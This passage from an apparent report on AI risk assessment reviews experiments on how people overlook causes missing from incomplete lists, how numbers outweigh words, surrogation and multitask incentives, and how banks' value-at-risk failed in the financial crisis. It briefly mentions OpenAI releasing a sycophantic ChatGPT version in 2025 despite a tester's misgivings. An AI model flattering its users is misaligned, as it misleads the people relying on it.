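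They do show that a government can both improve its forecasts and prepare for disasters that nobody has forecast. Whether it will do both depends on money and staff. Contingency planning, they write, "becomes very expensive very fast", and they want probability judgments to help decide which threats receive it. A threat that nobody has thought of has no estimated probability, so a government that allocates its whole planning budget this way will spend nothing on looking for new threats unless it first sets some money aside for that.

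## Experiments on what people overlook when causes are left off a list

Critics of quantified risk assessment say people who read an incomplete assessment don't allow for what it omits. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s, most famously with incomplete lists of reasons a car might not start. Their results largely support the critics on this point, although the lists they showed people contained no numbers.

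### The car that wouldn't start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein published the original experiment in *Fault Trees* (1978) and repeated its main figures in *Facts vs. Fears* (1980). They showed college students a fault tree for a car engine that fails to start. One group of 93 students saw the full tree, which had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, other engine problems and mischief, plus a seventh for "All Other Problems".

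Two smaller groups saw trees with three branches missing. The researchers removed the starting system, the ignition system and mischief for 29 students, and the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems for 26 others. Everyone then estimated how many of every 100 delays caused by a car that won't start come from each branch. The answers had to add up to 100. The researchers told every group in the instructions that the main categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

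Removing a branch from the tree moves the failures it covered, such as a broken starter motor, into "all other problems", so that category's share should grow. Students who saw the full tree put 7.8% of delays in that category and 39% on the three branches missing from the first pruned tree. Students who saw that pruned tree should therefore have put about 46.8% under "all other problems", but on average they put 14%.

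The researchers repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. Thirteen saw the full tree and 16 saw the first pruned one. The third column of the table below shows the answer people would give if they forgot the missing branches entirely and scaled up the remaining shares to total 100%.

| Who, and what was missing | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" if people forgot the missing branches | What they answered | "Other" if they allowed for them fully |
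|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students; starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 12.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students; battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 16.7% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics; starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 9.7% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The first group of students answered almost exactly as if starters, ignitions and vandals didn't exist. The mechanics made about a third of the adjustment needed to allow fully for the missing branches. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as lay people, which seems a little harsh, though with so few mechanics some of their advantage may be luck. It is also unclear how far such an advantage would carry over to AI, because a mechanic has seen hundreds of cars that wouldn't start and nobody has comparable experience with AI catastrophes.

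A second study found the same pattern, and people who had seen a pruned tree also gave a lower estimate of the total chance that a car would fail to start. This may be the more worrying result for risk assessment, because a regulator deciding whether to allow a technology usually cares more about the total danger than about how it divides among causes.

The "correct" figures in the table come from other people's answers, not from garage records. If listing a cause makes it look more common than it is, then even the students with the full tree assigned too large a share to the battery, the fuel system and other engine problems, and the right share for "all other problems" on the first pruned tree was higher than 46.8%. The experiment proves that at least one group was wrong, but not how much of the error came from each.

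The fault-tree results also can't show that numbers cause people to overlook missing causes. The trees contained no probabilities; the participants supplied those themselves. A safety report without numbers could mislead readers in the same way if it discussed batteries, fuel and engines but left out starter motors. To isolate the effect of numbers, a researcher would have to give people the same incomplete list with and without figures and compare how much they allowed for other causes. The results are good evidence that readers overlook omissions, but they give no reason to think that readers of a verbal assessment would overlook fewer.

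The missing causes were also familiar. Most drivers have heard of a faulty starter motor and could have thought of it with a little effort. They couldn't have come up with a cause that nobody had ever imagined, however hard they tried, so the experiment is mainly evidence about failures that somebody knew about and left out.

### Why people forget the missing branches

One explanation is availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In another study that Slovic and colleagues describe, people thought homicide killed about as many Americans as strokes, although strokes killed about 11 times as many. Newspapers reported homicides far more often. On this account, a branch labeled "ignition system" reminds people of ignition faults, while the label "all other problems" doesn't bring any particular fault to mind.

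A second possibility is that the boundaries between branches are unclear. A student who does think of a bad ignition wire may count it as a battery problem, because both are electrical. The estimate then still includes the missing cause, but under a different heading.

The third explanation is that people may trust the list, assuming that whoever drew the diagram included everything important. That would often be sensible, and someone reading a developer's safety report might reasonably assume the same.

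What an assessor should do depends on which explanation is right. If readers trust the list too much, a plain statement of who compiled it and what they left out could help. If the problem is ambiguity, sharper definitions would fix it. But if the problem is availability, a general warning that the list is incomplete won't do much, because it doesn't bring any particular cause to mind.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, designed an experiment to separate the effects of credibility, availability and ambiguity. They varied how credible the cover story was, to see whether people who had more reason to trust the tree would give less to "all other". They isolated availability by looking at which causes people could come up with, and ambiguity by looking at how people sorted causes into branches. Separating these effects is useful because a low figure for "all other"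 looks the same whether people forgot a cause or put it in another branch.

In the 1978 figures, the battery's share and the fuel system's share grew by nearly the same proportion, 64% and 60%, when the ignition and starting branches were removed. This looks more like forgetting than like students filing electrical faults under the battery, which should have made the battery's share grow much more than the fuel system's. In the other pruned tree, the ignition system's share rose from 14% to 34%, while mischief rose only from 5% to 7%, so some students may have put fuel or engine trouble under ignition. With fewer than 30 students in each group, neither comparison is strong evidence.

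*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* later confirmed, in its first experiment, that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased but still didn't adjust completely for the missing causes. Its second experiment examined the availability explanation, that the label "all other problems" is a poor cue for remembering specific faults.

### How the number of categories affects the answer

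A simpler process might also explain part of the result. *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* reports that people's probabilities lean toward an equal split among whatever events the analyst has listed. It suggests that people start by giving every event the same probability and then adjust too little. People given a list of four causes would start at 25% for each, and people given seven would start at about 14%.

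This fits another of Fischhoff and colleagues' findings, that people thought the same causes were more important when those causes were split across two branches of the tree instead of one. Adding more detail to the tree had only small effects.

The wording of a question can change the list of outcomes people consider without their noticing. If someone asks whether next Sunday will be hotter than every other day of the week, you might think of two outcomes, hotter or not, and start from a probability of one half. If they ask whether the hottest day of the week will be Sunday, you are more likely to think of seven days and start from one seventh. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* repeated a well-known 2003 study of this effect by Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich. The replication found the effect in some scenarios, though weaker than before, and didn't find it consistently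 in others. So the number of categories probably influences people's estimates, but how much varies from question to question.

*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* looks for a way to reduce the bias. It models a person's stated probability as a mixture of the support they see for an event and a prior belief that all the listed events are equally likely. With n events on the list, and a weight w on the equal split, that can be written as

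stated probability = (1 − w) × support + w × 1/n

Suppose the support for sabotage as the cause of an accident is 10%, and the investigator gives an equal split among the listed choices a weight, w, of a quarter. If the choices are "sabotage" and "something else", the investigator will answer 7.5% + 12.5% = 20%. With five choices, the answer falls to 7.5% + 5% = 12.5%. An analyst who had both answers could work out w and the support. Sabotage's equal share fell by 30 percentage points, from 50% to 20%, and the answer fell by 7.5 points, so w must be 7.5/30, or a quarter, and the support 10%.

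This only works if w stays the same between the two questions, and the uneven replication gives some reason to doubt that it does. Still, asking the same question with a short list and a long one takes little effort, and if the answers differ a lot, the analyst at least learns that the figure depends on how the list is drawn up. The comparison won't reveal causes missing from both lists.

### Breaking a danger into parts

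The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a more general theory in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. In their model, each hypothesis has some amount of support in a person's mind, and the probability they give to A rather than B is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

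where s(A) is the support for A. Spelling out what a hypothesis includes, which psychologists call unpacking, tends to increase its support. Imagine an investigator for whom "mechanical fault" has a support of 6 and "something else" has 2. She gives the mechanical fault a probability of 6/8, or 75%. A colleague then breaks "something else" into sabotage, bad weather and poor maintenance, and their combined support comes to 4. The probability of a mechanical fault drops to 60%, although nobody has learned anything new about the accident.

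*Support Theory* reports experiments that confirm this. People judged a hypothesis more probable when the researchers split it into specific possibilities, and less probable when they split the alternative instead. The pruned trees shown to the students did the reverse, grouping starter motors and ignition faults into a vague remainder.

Unpacking is therefore an obvious remedy for an incomplete list. Before estimating the share of "all other problems", people could list as many of those problems as they can think of, and the theory predicts that they would then give the category more weight. This would help most with causes that someone in the group already knows about, and much less with causes that nobody in the group knows about, except by reminding people that their first list was incomplete.

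But unpacking can also push estimates too high. In the same experiments, people's probabilities for a hypothesis and its opposite added up to 100%, as they should, but their probabilities for the separate parts of an event tended to add up to more than their probability for the whole. A forecaster might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2%, and then, asked separately about misuse, loss of control, war and everything else, give 1% to each. If the four categories don't overlap, those answers imply a total of 4%. The second figure may be better, because the questions brought up dangers the forecaster had forgotten, or worse, because the forecaster rounded up four small chances. The inconsistency alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

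This makes it hard to compare top-down with bottom-up estimates of AI risk, because a higher bottom-up estimate could reflect either more careful thought or just more questions. Descriptions may matter even more for AI risk than they did in the car experiment. Participants in that experiment judged frequencies (the number of delays out of 100), and according to *Support Theory* the excess is larger when people judge probabilities. Forecasters can't picture 100 AI catastrophes, so there is no natural way to ask about one as a frequency.

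### What scenario exercises do to people's judgment

Critics of risk figures often recommend scenario analysis instead, and companies have used it for decades. By 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000 companies in one survey said they used it. Its supporters hope that working through several futures will make people less sure they know what is coming.

People often underestimate how uncertain they should be. When someone gives a range they are 98% sure contains the right answer, they should be wrong 2% of the time. In the experiments Slovic and colleagues reviewed, people were wrong 20% to 50% of the time. Experts can do just as badly. In one test, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before the clay under it failed, and each gave a range with a 50% chance of being right. All seven ranges missed. If the engineers had judged their own uncertainty correctly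 and made independent mistakes, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128.

Instruction only partly solves this. In another experiment, people who had heard a 20-minute lecture on probability gave odds of 50 to 1 or more on about a third of their answers, while an earlier group without the lecture had given odds above 50 to 1 more than half the time. But only 83% of the lecture group's answers at 50 to 1 or more were right, when at least 98% should have been.

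Paul Schoemaker, a decision researcher who studied scenario planning, ran two experiments in 1993 on whether scenarios change the ranges people give, and two more on whether their beliefs stay consistent. He concluded that scenarios seem to work by using one bias, the conjunction fallacy, to counter another, overconfidence. The conjunction fallacy is the tendency to find a detailed story more likely than a vague statement, even when the story is a special case of that statement. For example, "a bank fails after hackers destroy its records" can't be more probable than "a bank fails", but it is easier to picture. A good scenario makes an unusual future feel possible in the same way, so it can make an overconfident person less sure of the future they expect.

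If scenarios work that way, a mild one may leave people overconfident and a gripping one may frighten them too much, and the two errors need not be the same size. Slovic and colleagues give the example of scientists working on recombinant DNA, a way of combining genes from different organisms, who publicly raised the remote risk that new organisms might escape and cause contamination. The scientists soon regretted it, because the public discussion made the danger easier to imagine and therefore seem more likely, regardless of the evidence.

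The experiments on confidence also disagree. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of scenario planning on field experts' judgment of long-range investment decisions*, call the evidence that scenario planning affects managers' thinking "almost nonexistent". They reviewed the literature and found only three earlier experiments, all with students. Two of these, Schoemaker's and one by Kuhn and Sniezek in 1996, tested confidence and reached opposite conclusions.

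Phadnis and colleagues then ran three field experiments with experts who were judging long-range investments. The experts' opinion of an investment rose or fell depending on how well it did in the scenario they were considering, but using several scenarios didn't make them more or less confident overall. This is probably the best evidence, because the participants knew the field and the decisions resembled real ones. It suggests that scenarios do change people's minds, but that the effect depends heavily on which scenarios are chosen. An organization that writes three scenarios about cyberattacks and none about loss of control may prepare well for cyberattacks but overlook other failures, as the students with the pruned tree overlooked the causes left off it.

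Scenario exercises can also produce the inflated totals that *Support Theory* predicts. Tetlock found that when experts unpacked the possible futures, their probabilities could add up to more than 100%. According to CXO Advisory, an investment research firm that summarized Tetlock's book on expert political judgment, people tend to overestimate the probability of rare events, and experts do so more than dilettantes. Scenario exercises could make this worse, because many of the futures that scenario writers choose to describe are rare.

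In *Better forecasting*, Jason Collins describes how Tetlock's forecasting project trained some participants in probabilistic reasoning and others in scenario development, for less than an hour a year. The scenario training told people to explore their assumptions, consider best and worst cases, and check that the probabilities of all the options added up to 100%. Collins considers the project's training a rare exception to the rule that teaching people about their biases does little to improve their decisions.

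Requiring probabilities to total 100% doesn't determine which ones should be reduced. Suppose an expert gives three futures 60%, 40% and 20%. Dividing each by 1.2 brings the total down to 100%, but if the expert had exaggerated only the most vivid one, the other two are now too low. If the list includes "something else", that is an easy place to cut. The students in the car experiment had to make their answers add up to 100, but still gave far too little to the causes missing from their list. An analyst might do better to reserve a share for unlisted causes first, then divide the rest among the scenarios.

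## Experiments on how numbers change the weight given to evidence

The students with the pruned fault tree overlooked causes that nobody had shown them. Critics of quantified risk assessment also worry that people will neglect dangers described in words when other dangers have numbers. A large set of experiments suggests that people give too little weight to whatever lacks a number. But when researchers expressed the same probabilities to security officials in numbers instead of words, the officials didn't become more reckless, and some became more cautious.

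### When only one attribute has a number

In *Does counting change what counts?*, Chang, Kirgios and colleagues (2024) report 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analysis for every experiment before collecting the data. In most of the experiments, participants chose between two options, each better than the other on one attribute. The researchers randomly chose which attribute to show as a number and showed the other in words, icons or a bar graph, without changing the options themselves.

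In the first test, 1,000 people chose between two hotels. Hotel Luxe cost $400 a night and had five stars, and Hotel Milton cost $100 and had three. Half saw the ratings as numbers and the prices as rows of cash symbols, and 51.6% of them chose Hotel Luxe. The other half saw the prices as numbers and the ratings as rows of stars, and 33.0% of them chose it. Chang and colleagues call this quantification fixation, a tendency to favor whichever option is better on the attribute shown as a number.

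The icons alone might have caused this, because the gap between $100 and $400 may feel bigger than the gap between one cash symbol and four. The researchers therefore repeated the test with other formats. In one version, participants chose a conference site with the help of a key that matched every verbal rating to a score ("excellent" meant 5 and "moderate" meant 3). The better-connected site was chosen by 78.0% of participants when the score for transport connections was a number, and by 60.8% when the score for sustainability was a number. This result suggests that an AI developer's "low" or "high" rating would carry less weight than a number beside it, even if the developer published a key to its ratings.

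The effect also appeared when participants had money at stake. In one experiment, they hired a real person to play a trivia game and earned five cents for each correct answer. They saw each candidate's scores in a math game and a game about angles. When the math scores were shown as numbers, 66.5% hired the candidate who was better at math, compared with 54.5% when the angles scores were shown as numbers. Math scores were the better predictor of trivia performance, so participants who saw the angles scores as numbers earned 6% less. In a nationally representative sample of 602 Americans choosing which of two charities would receive a dollar, the corresponding gap was 30 percentage points.

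The stakes in these experiments were small, and few of the participants were experts in what they were judging. The only test outside a survey or laboratory was the least conclusive. The researchers used social media ads to recruit people to vote on which charity would get $1,000, but only 236 took part. The gap was about 13 points in the expected direction, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

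### Why numbers carry more weight

Chang and colleagues attribute much of the effect to comparison fluency, which is how easy it is, and feels, to use information to judge differences. People can easily see that 5 is two more than 3, but they need an extra step to work out how much better "excellent" is than "moderate", even with a key.

They tested this explanation by making the numbers harder to compare. In an experiment, 2,000 people chose between two plans for a park, one with a higher score for public benefit and the other with a higher score for efficiency. Some saw scores of 75/100 and 25/100, while others saw the same values written as 51/68 and 23/92. With the easy numbers, 84.1% chose the more beneficial park when benefit was given as a number, and 75.0% did when efficiency was. With the awkward fractions, the pattern reversed, to 72.7% and 78.4%. So people seem to favor numbers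 because they can compare them easily.

Another possibility is that people take a number as a hint that an attribute is important, because somebody chose to measure it. The researchers tested this by asking 500 people whether cost or travel time mattered more in choosing a restaurant. When the cost was a number, 72.4% said cost, and when the travel time was a number, 76.4% said cost. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and it was in the opposite direction from what this explanation predicts. The result might be different inside a company, where the staff know who decided what to measure. If managers commission a score for hacking ability and nothing for loss of control, employees could reasonably conclude that managers care more about hacking.

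In the national sample, participants took a short math test and rated how comfortable they were with numbers on a six-point scale. Their test scores didn't predict how strongly the numbers swayed them, but each extra point of comfort was associated with an effect about 10 percentage points larger. If the same is true of professionals, the people who write and read quantified risk assessments may be swayed more by numbers than the average person, because someone who dislikes numbers is unlikely to choose that job.

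Replacing single figures with ranges, as critics of precise risk figures often ask, didn't remove the effect. Numbers still swayed people when Chang and colleagues gave restaurant prices as "$25 to $45" instead of "$35". Making participants wait ten seconds before they chose didn't eliminate the effect either.

A company deciding whether to release an AI model may have favorable test scores but also a tester's written misgivings, as OpenAI did before it released a sycophantic version of ChatGPT in 2025. These experiments give some reason to expect that managers in that position will give the misgivings less weight than they would if both kinds of evidence came in the same form. Every participant in the hotel test could see both the price and the rating, so the results apply to dangers that somebody has described without quantifying them, and not to dangers missing from the assessment.

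### When a number replaces a word

Intelligence agencies have argued for decades about whether analysts should state probabilities as numbers. Opponents say a figure suggests more rigor than the evidence supports. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) derived testable predictions from this complaint. If numbers create an illusion of rigor, they should make decision makers more willing to approve a risky operation, or at least make them react more strongly to both good and bad odds. Numbers should also make them less willing to wait for more information.

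The researchers recruited 407 national security officials at two American military colleges, most of them US officers at about the rank of colonel, and 3,017 people online. In the main scenario, a terrorist group was holding three aid workers hostage in Syria. One version of the briefing said it was "likely" that the hostages were in a particular compound and "very likely" that special forces could rescue them alive if they were there. Another version gave these chances as 65% and 80%. Both versions warned that the judgments were subjective and based on incomplete information.

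None of the predictions held up. Among 199 officials who read only this scenario, average support for the raid was 5.33 on a seven-point scale when the probabilities were in words and 4.52 when they were in numbers. Average willingness to wait for more information was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. The other 208 officials read this scenario and two others, about a drone strike and a plan to aid local forces. Their support was only 0.10 points lower overall with numbers, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. Among the online participants who took this test, support was 0.45 points lower with numbers, a statistically significant difference.

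It isn't clear why numbers made some people more cautious. Friedman and colleagues leave open whether readers thought harder about the risks or simply disliked acting on figures. Numbers may also have helped readers combine the chances of the plan's two steps. A 65% chance that the hostages are there and an 80% chance of freeing them if they are give the raid a 52% chance of success. This is easy to miss when the chances are described as "likely" and "very likely".

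Some readers may instead have turned against the raid because the numbers implied more danger than the words. The briefing called it "unlikely" that the raid would hurt civilians, and the numerical version put the chance at 35%. But an earlier review that Friedman and colleagues cite found that people typically take "unlikely" to mean about 16%. This explanation would still count against the idea that numbers make people complacent, but the fall in support would then depend on how the researchers translated the words into numbers.

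The greater willingness to wait is the closest any of these experiments came to measuring crowding out. It goes against the critics, but it is an indirect measure. Officials who wanted more information may have wanted to know whether the hostages were really in the compound, which was already on the list of uncertainties. The survey didn't ask them to look for dangers the briefing had left out, and none of the other experiments described here measured whether people search for unlisted catastrophes. Officials also risked nothing by saying in a survey that they would wait, while a real delay might lead to the hostages' deaths.

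### How both results can be true

The two research teams asked different questions. Chang and colleagues usually had participants weigh a number against something that wasn't a number. Friedman and colleagues switched every probability in the briefing from words to numbers, so no risk gained an advantage over another.

One of Chang and colleagues' experiments made both comparisons. They asked 2,000 people to choose which of two software engineers to promote. One had a 95% chance of advancing in the company and a 70% chance of staying there. The other had an 80% chance of advancing and a 90% chance of staying. Some participants saw these probabilities in words, such as "almost certain" for 95%, with a key that gave the equivalent numbers.

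| How the probabilities appeared | Chose the engineer likelier to advance |
|---|---|
| All in words | 32.7% |
| All as numbers | 27.9% |
| Only advancement as a number | 44.2% |
| Only staying as a number | 21.8% |

Switching every attribute from words to numbers made no significant difference to which engineer people chose. When only one attribute was given as a number, people were more likely to choose the engineer who was better on that attribute.

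Quantification fixation can occur even when people have only one option. In their *Supplementary Materials*, Chang and colleagues describe showing people a single hotel and asking whether they would book it. When the rating was a number, 72.4% would book Hotel Luxe, compared with 40.2% when the price was the number. So the mixture of formats is a more likely explanation for the studies' disagreement than the fact that hotel guests compared two options while officials judged one plan.

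At an AI developer, a number could therefore make people more careful about one danger and less careful about another. Suppose a board reads that the chance of a serious cyberattack is "low" and that loss of control is "a real concern". If somebody replaces "low" with 2%, the board may think harder about cyberattacks, as some of the officials did about the raid, but it may also start to neglect loss of control, which still has no number.

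Based on the table, presenting both dangers in the same form would probably be fairer to loss of control than mixing numbers and words. The board could ask for a rough probability of loss of control, though that number may have no sound basis. Or it could ask for both dangers to be described in words, though directors may interpret the same words differently.

### People who produce the numbers

Using numbers may affect analysts who write assessments differently from the officials who read them. In a second experiment, Friedman and colleagues asked 208 of the officials and 1,561 people online how likely various statements were to be true, such as that Russia's economy grew in 2014. Some answered in percentages and others picked one of seven phrases, from "remote" to "almost certain".

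The researchers graded the answers with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. Someone who gives 90% to a true statement scores 0.01, and someone who gives 90% to a false one scores 0.81, so lower is better. Officials who used percentages scored 14% worse than officials who used phrases. Among the online participants, those who used percentages scored 11% worse.

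The difference in accuracy came from overconfidence. Officials who used percentages gave answers an average of 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 points for those who used phrases. The least accurate officials accounted for most of the gap. Without the worst quarter, it shrank from 14% to 5%, and in the better half there was no significant gap.

These figures depend partly on how the researchers translated phrases into probabilities, which nobody can do exactly. With two other translations, the gap among officials was only 6% and 8%. It's reasonably clear that percentages made the answers worse, but less clear by how much.

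For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) later collected more than 63,000 judgments from 1,894 officials in over 40 countries. The officials were badly overconfident. When they said something had a 90% chance of being true, it was true less than 60% of the time. Those who answered in words weren't much better. The statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time. Numbers may make overconfidence somewhat worse, but people would still be overconfident without them, and percentages make it easier to show people their mistakes.

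Before the survey, Friedman gave a random group of 689 officials material explaining that earlier participants had been overconfident, with a graph showing by how much. They spent an average of two minutes reading it. Their average Brier score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for 643 officials who hadn't seen it, and almost all of the improvement came from being less certain.

This is an impressive improvement for two minutes of training, but even the trained officials did worse on average than someone who answered 50% to every question, which gives a score of 0.250. They also answered the questions straight after reading the material, so the experiment didn't measure whether the lesson lasted.

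Training of this kind can make people less sure of their answers, but it won't help them notice which questions are missing. Friedman also asked some officials for the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and others for the chance of the reverse. The two average answers should add up to no more than 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%. Officials gave a possibility too much probability when asked about it directly. This suggests that missing questions matter because a danger left out of an assessment isn't given that extra probability.

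### When the measure replaces the goal

Managers can also forget what a number was supposed to measure, which accounting researchers call surrogation. *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation* (Akinyele, 2019) gives the example of a company that wants satisfied customers and measures their satisfaction with a survey. The survey can't capture everything about satisfaction, but managers may come to treat a higher score as the goal and make decisions that raise it without making customers more satisfied.

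Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012), in *Lost in Translation*, tested whether surrogation, or treating a measure as if it were the goal itself, depends on how a company pays people. In two experiments, people whose pay depended on a single measure of a strategic goal were more prone to surrogation than people whose pay depended on several measures of it. The researchers explain surrogation as attribute substitution, in which someone faced with a hard question answers an easier one without noticing. In the same way, a manager at an AI company might answer "Did it pass the tests?" instead of "Is this model safe?"

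Akinyele ran a similar experiment online with 80 people who played managers. Those on performance pay surrogated more than those on a fixed wage. He also varied whether the imaginary company valued control or flexibility, which made no significant difference. However, 80 people in four groups is too few to rule out a modest effect.

Giving managers more say over what they are measuring seems to reduce surrogation. Akinyele describes a 2013 follow-up by Choi and colleagues in which people who had helped choose the company's strategy surrogated less, while people who had only discussed it did not. A later experiment, *Reducing Strategy Surrogation* (2023), tested the effect of letting managers change the measures themselves. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *How organisations can tackle unconscious bias in decision-making*, this reduced surrogation, especially in industries that were changing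 quickly. AI is changing quickly, so a dashboard with fixed indicators may be riskier there than in a more settled industry.

Adding measures solves only part of the problem. The Center for AI Safety's dashboard combines six tests of risky behavior, and a manager who watches all six is probably less likely to confuse any one of them with safety. But if a model has a fault that none of the six can detect, the manager will be just as wrong as before. The experiments also apply most directly to companies that pay or promote people according to test results. Surrogation could still happen where a safety team's salaries don't depend on its scores, but Choi and colleagues' results give less reason to expect it.

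### Rewarding the work that can be measured

Managers can neglect unmeasured work even if they understand what their numbers leave out. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) shows how this follows from ordinary incentives. Its main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test results. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to drop whatever the tests don't cover, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Both can happen in the model, because a bonus affects how people divide their time as well as how hard they work.

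Suppose that a safety tester is happy to work 40 hours a week for a fixed salary and doesn't mind how she spends them. She can run standard tests on an AI model, which her manager can count, or look for new kinds of failure, which the manager can't measure. Call the hours she spends on these tasks t₁ and t₂, and suppose that the value of her work to the company is

value = t₁ × t₂

so that it's worth nothing if she neglects either task completely. On a fixed salary, her manager can simply ask her to split her time evenly, and the value is 20 × 20 = 400.

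Now the company adds a bonus of $10 for every hour of standard testing. Each hour she moves from searching to testing earns her $10, and she loses nothing by moving it, so she moves all of them. Even if the bonus persuades her to work 45 hours instead of 40, the value of her work is 45 × 0 = 0. A bonus of $1 an hour would also have ended the searching.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a more general version of this. If an unmeasured task is essential and the worker can move effort freely between it and a measured one, the best contract of the kind they study has no bonus, even though a bonus would increase the measured work.

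The result depends on strong assumptions. A tester who enjoys looking for new failures, or worries about them, won't give it up for a dollar an hour. If the search rarely turned up anything useful, the company might gain more from the extra testing than it lost. The model also assumes the two tasks compete for the same hours, which isn't always true. Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider tasks where doing more of one makes the other easier. Rewarding the measured task then increases the unmeasured one too.

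Advocates of quantified risk assessment and their critics seem to disagree about which of these cases applies. If Paté-Cornell is right that analysts have to imagine failures before they can estimate them, paying people to produce good estimates should lead them to spend more time imagining failures. That seems plausible for a team building a risk model from scratch, but much less so for a team that runs the same tests on each new AI model. Rerunning a test doesn't require anyone to think of a new failure, and it takes time they could have spent doing so.

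The theory also suggests a remedy. The company can give the two tasks to different people, paying the testers by results and the people looking for new failures a fixed salary. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite some evidence that businesses already think this way. In the electronics industry, companies were more likely to use their own employees than independent sales agents when it was hard to measure what each salesperson had sold. That pattern fits the theory, but the evidence is observational rather than experimental, so other differences between the companies could explain it.

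Assigning testing and the search for new failures to different people would protect the hours a company spends on the search, but might not protect the searchers' influence. They would still have to describe their findings to managers, probably in words, at the same meeting where the testers presented their scores.

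## How value-at-risk works and what it missed

Large banks began using value-at-risk (VaR) in the early 1990s to measure how much they could lose on their trades. *Risk Mismanagement* (Nocera, 2009), a *New York Times* article from the financial crisis, reports that top executives usually knew the day's figure within minutes of the market's close. Banks also recorded their actual daily gains and losses, so researchers can compare VaR with the results, which nobody can yet do with estimates of AI catastrophe. VaR did badly in crises, but the reasons vary, and only some come from the measure itself.

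### How banks calculate it

A bank chooses a period, usually one day, and a small probability, usually 1%. Let F(x) be the probability that the bank's result for the period will be x or worse, counting losses as negative numbers. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, define VaR as

VaR = F⁻¹(1%)

which is the lowest result x for which F(x) is at least 1%. Banks usually drop the minus sign when they report it. A bank with a one-day "99% VaR" of $50 million expects to lose more than $50 million on one trading day in 100, or two or three times a year. Each such day is a breach.

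Nobody knows the true F, so the bank has to estimate it, most often by historical simulation. The steps below are close to those in *Testimony of Richard Bookstaber* (2009), which Bookstaber gave to Congress after managing risk at Salomon Brothers and two large hedge funds. They use an invented bank that holds $100 million in shares and $200 million in bonds.

1. The bank lists everything it holds today.
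2. It looks up how much the price of each holding changed on each of the past 500 trading days, which is about two years.
3. It applies each day's changes to today's holdings. On a day when shares fell 3% and bonds rose 0.5%, today's portfolio would have lost $3 million on the shares and gained $1 million on the bonds, a net loss of $2 million.
4. It sorts the 500 results from worst to best. Since 1% of 500 is five, the fifth-worst result is the VaR.

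At a real bank, the calculation can involve several thousand prices and rates. The five banks that O'Brien and Szerszen studied used between one and five years of price history, averaging about three. Because VaR combines today's holdings with past prices, it can change quickly when a bank buys something risky but changes slowly when markets become more turbulent.

### Losses beyond the cutoff

Suppose a trading position gains $10 million on 99.5% of days and loses $1 billion on the other 0.5%. Losses occur on fewer than 1% of days, so the 1% cutoff falls among the days with gains, and the bank would report a $10 million gain as its VaR, not a loss. The VaR would be the same if the position lost $2 billion on the bad days instead.

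The position earns $4.95 million a day on average, so a bank might reasonably want it if it could survive losing $1 billion about once a year. VaR gives the bank no help in deciding whether it could. Expected shortfall, the main alternative to VaR, is the average result on the worst days. Half of this position's worst 1% of days are disasters and half are ordinary, so the average is

0.5 × (−$1,000 million) + 0.5 × $10 million = −$495 million

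O'Brien and Szerszen use a slightly different definition, the average loss on days that breach VaR, which here gives the full $1 billion. The two definitions agree when losses vary smoothly instead of jumping from one value to another. Under either definition, the bank would see that it was taking a very large risk.

Expected shortfall is harder to estimate than VaR, though. With 500 days of history it is an average of five results, and one extreme day can change it a lot. O'Brien and Szerszen estimated it from banks' trading results. Their estimates were reasonably close to the average loss on breach days before the financial crisis, but losses on breach days during the crisis were much larger than estimated. The measure also can't reveal a loss that is missing from the data. The position in the example has about a 29% chance of going a year of 250 trading days without a disaster. A bank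 that relied on data from such a year would calculate an expected shortfall of plus $10 million, the same as its VaR.

### Calm data, missing positions and forced selling

People most often criticize VaR for not measuring how large losses beyond the cutoff could be. Banks can also calculate it using data from a short or unusually calm period, leave out positions or risks, or sell in response to the same signal as everyone else. Replacing VaR with expected shortfall would do little to fix these other problems.

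Markets were very calm in the years before the financial crisis. Jorion (2009), in *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis*, estimates that the S&P 500 index of American shares typically moved only 0.7% a day from 2004 to 2006. A bank that relied on those years would have badly underestimated the risk in the next two. A longer history helps only up to a point. Bookstaber gives the example of two assets that moved together for half of the past and in opposite directions for the other half. Over the full history they appear unrelated, which was never true. *When risk models hallucinate*, a VoxEU column, uses "hallucination" for what happens when people make a model forecast extreme events that its data don't contain.

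A bank can leave a position out of its value-at-risk calculation because the position is off its balance sheet, too complex to model, or too new. Bookstaber says such omissions were common at large institutions. A bank can also include a position but leave out one of its risks. Jorion's example is a trader who buys a company's bond along with a contract that pays out if the company defaults. Most banks' systems treated the bond and the contract as exposed to exactly the same risk, so the pair seemed almost riskless. In 2008 the gap between their prices widened sharply, and traders lost a lot of money on pairs like this.

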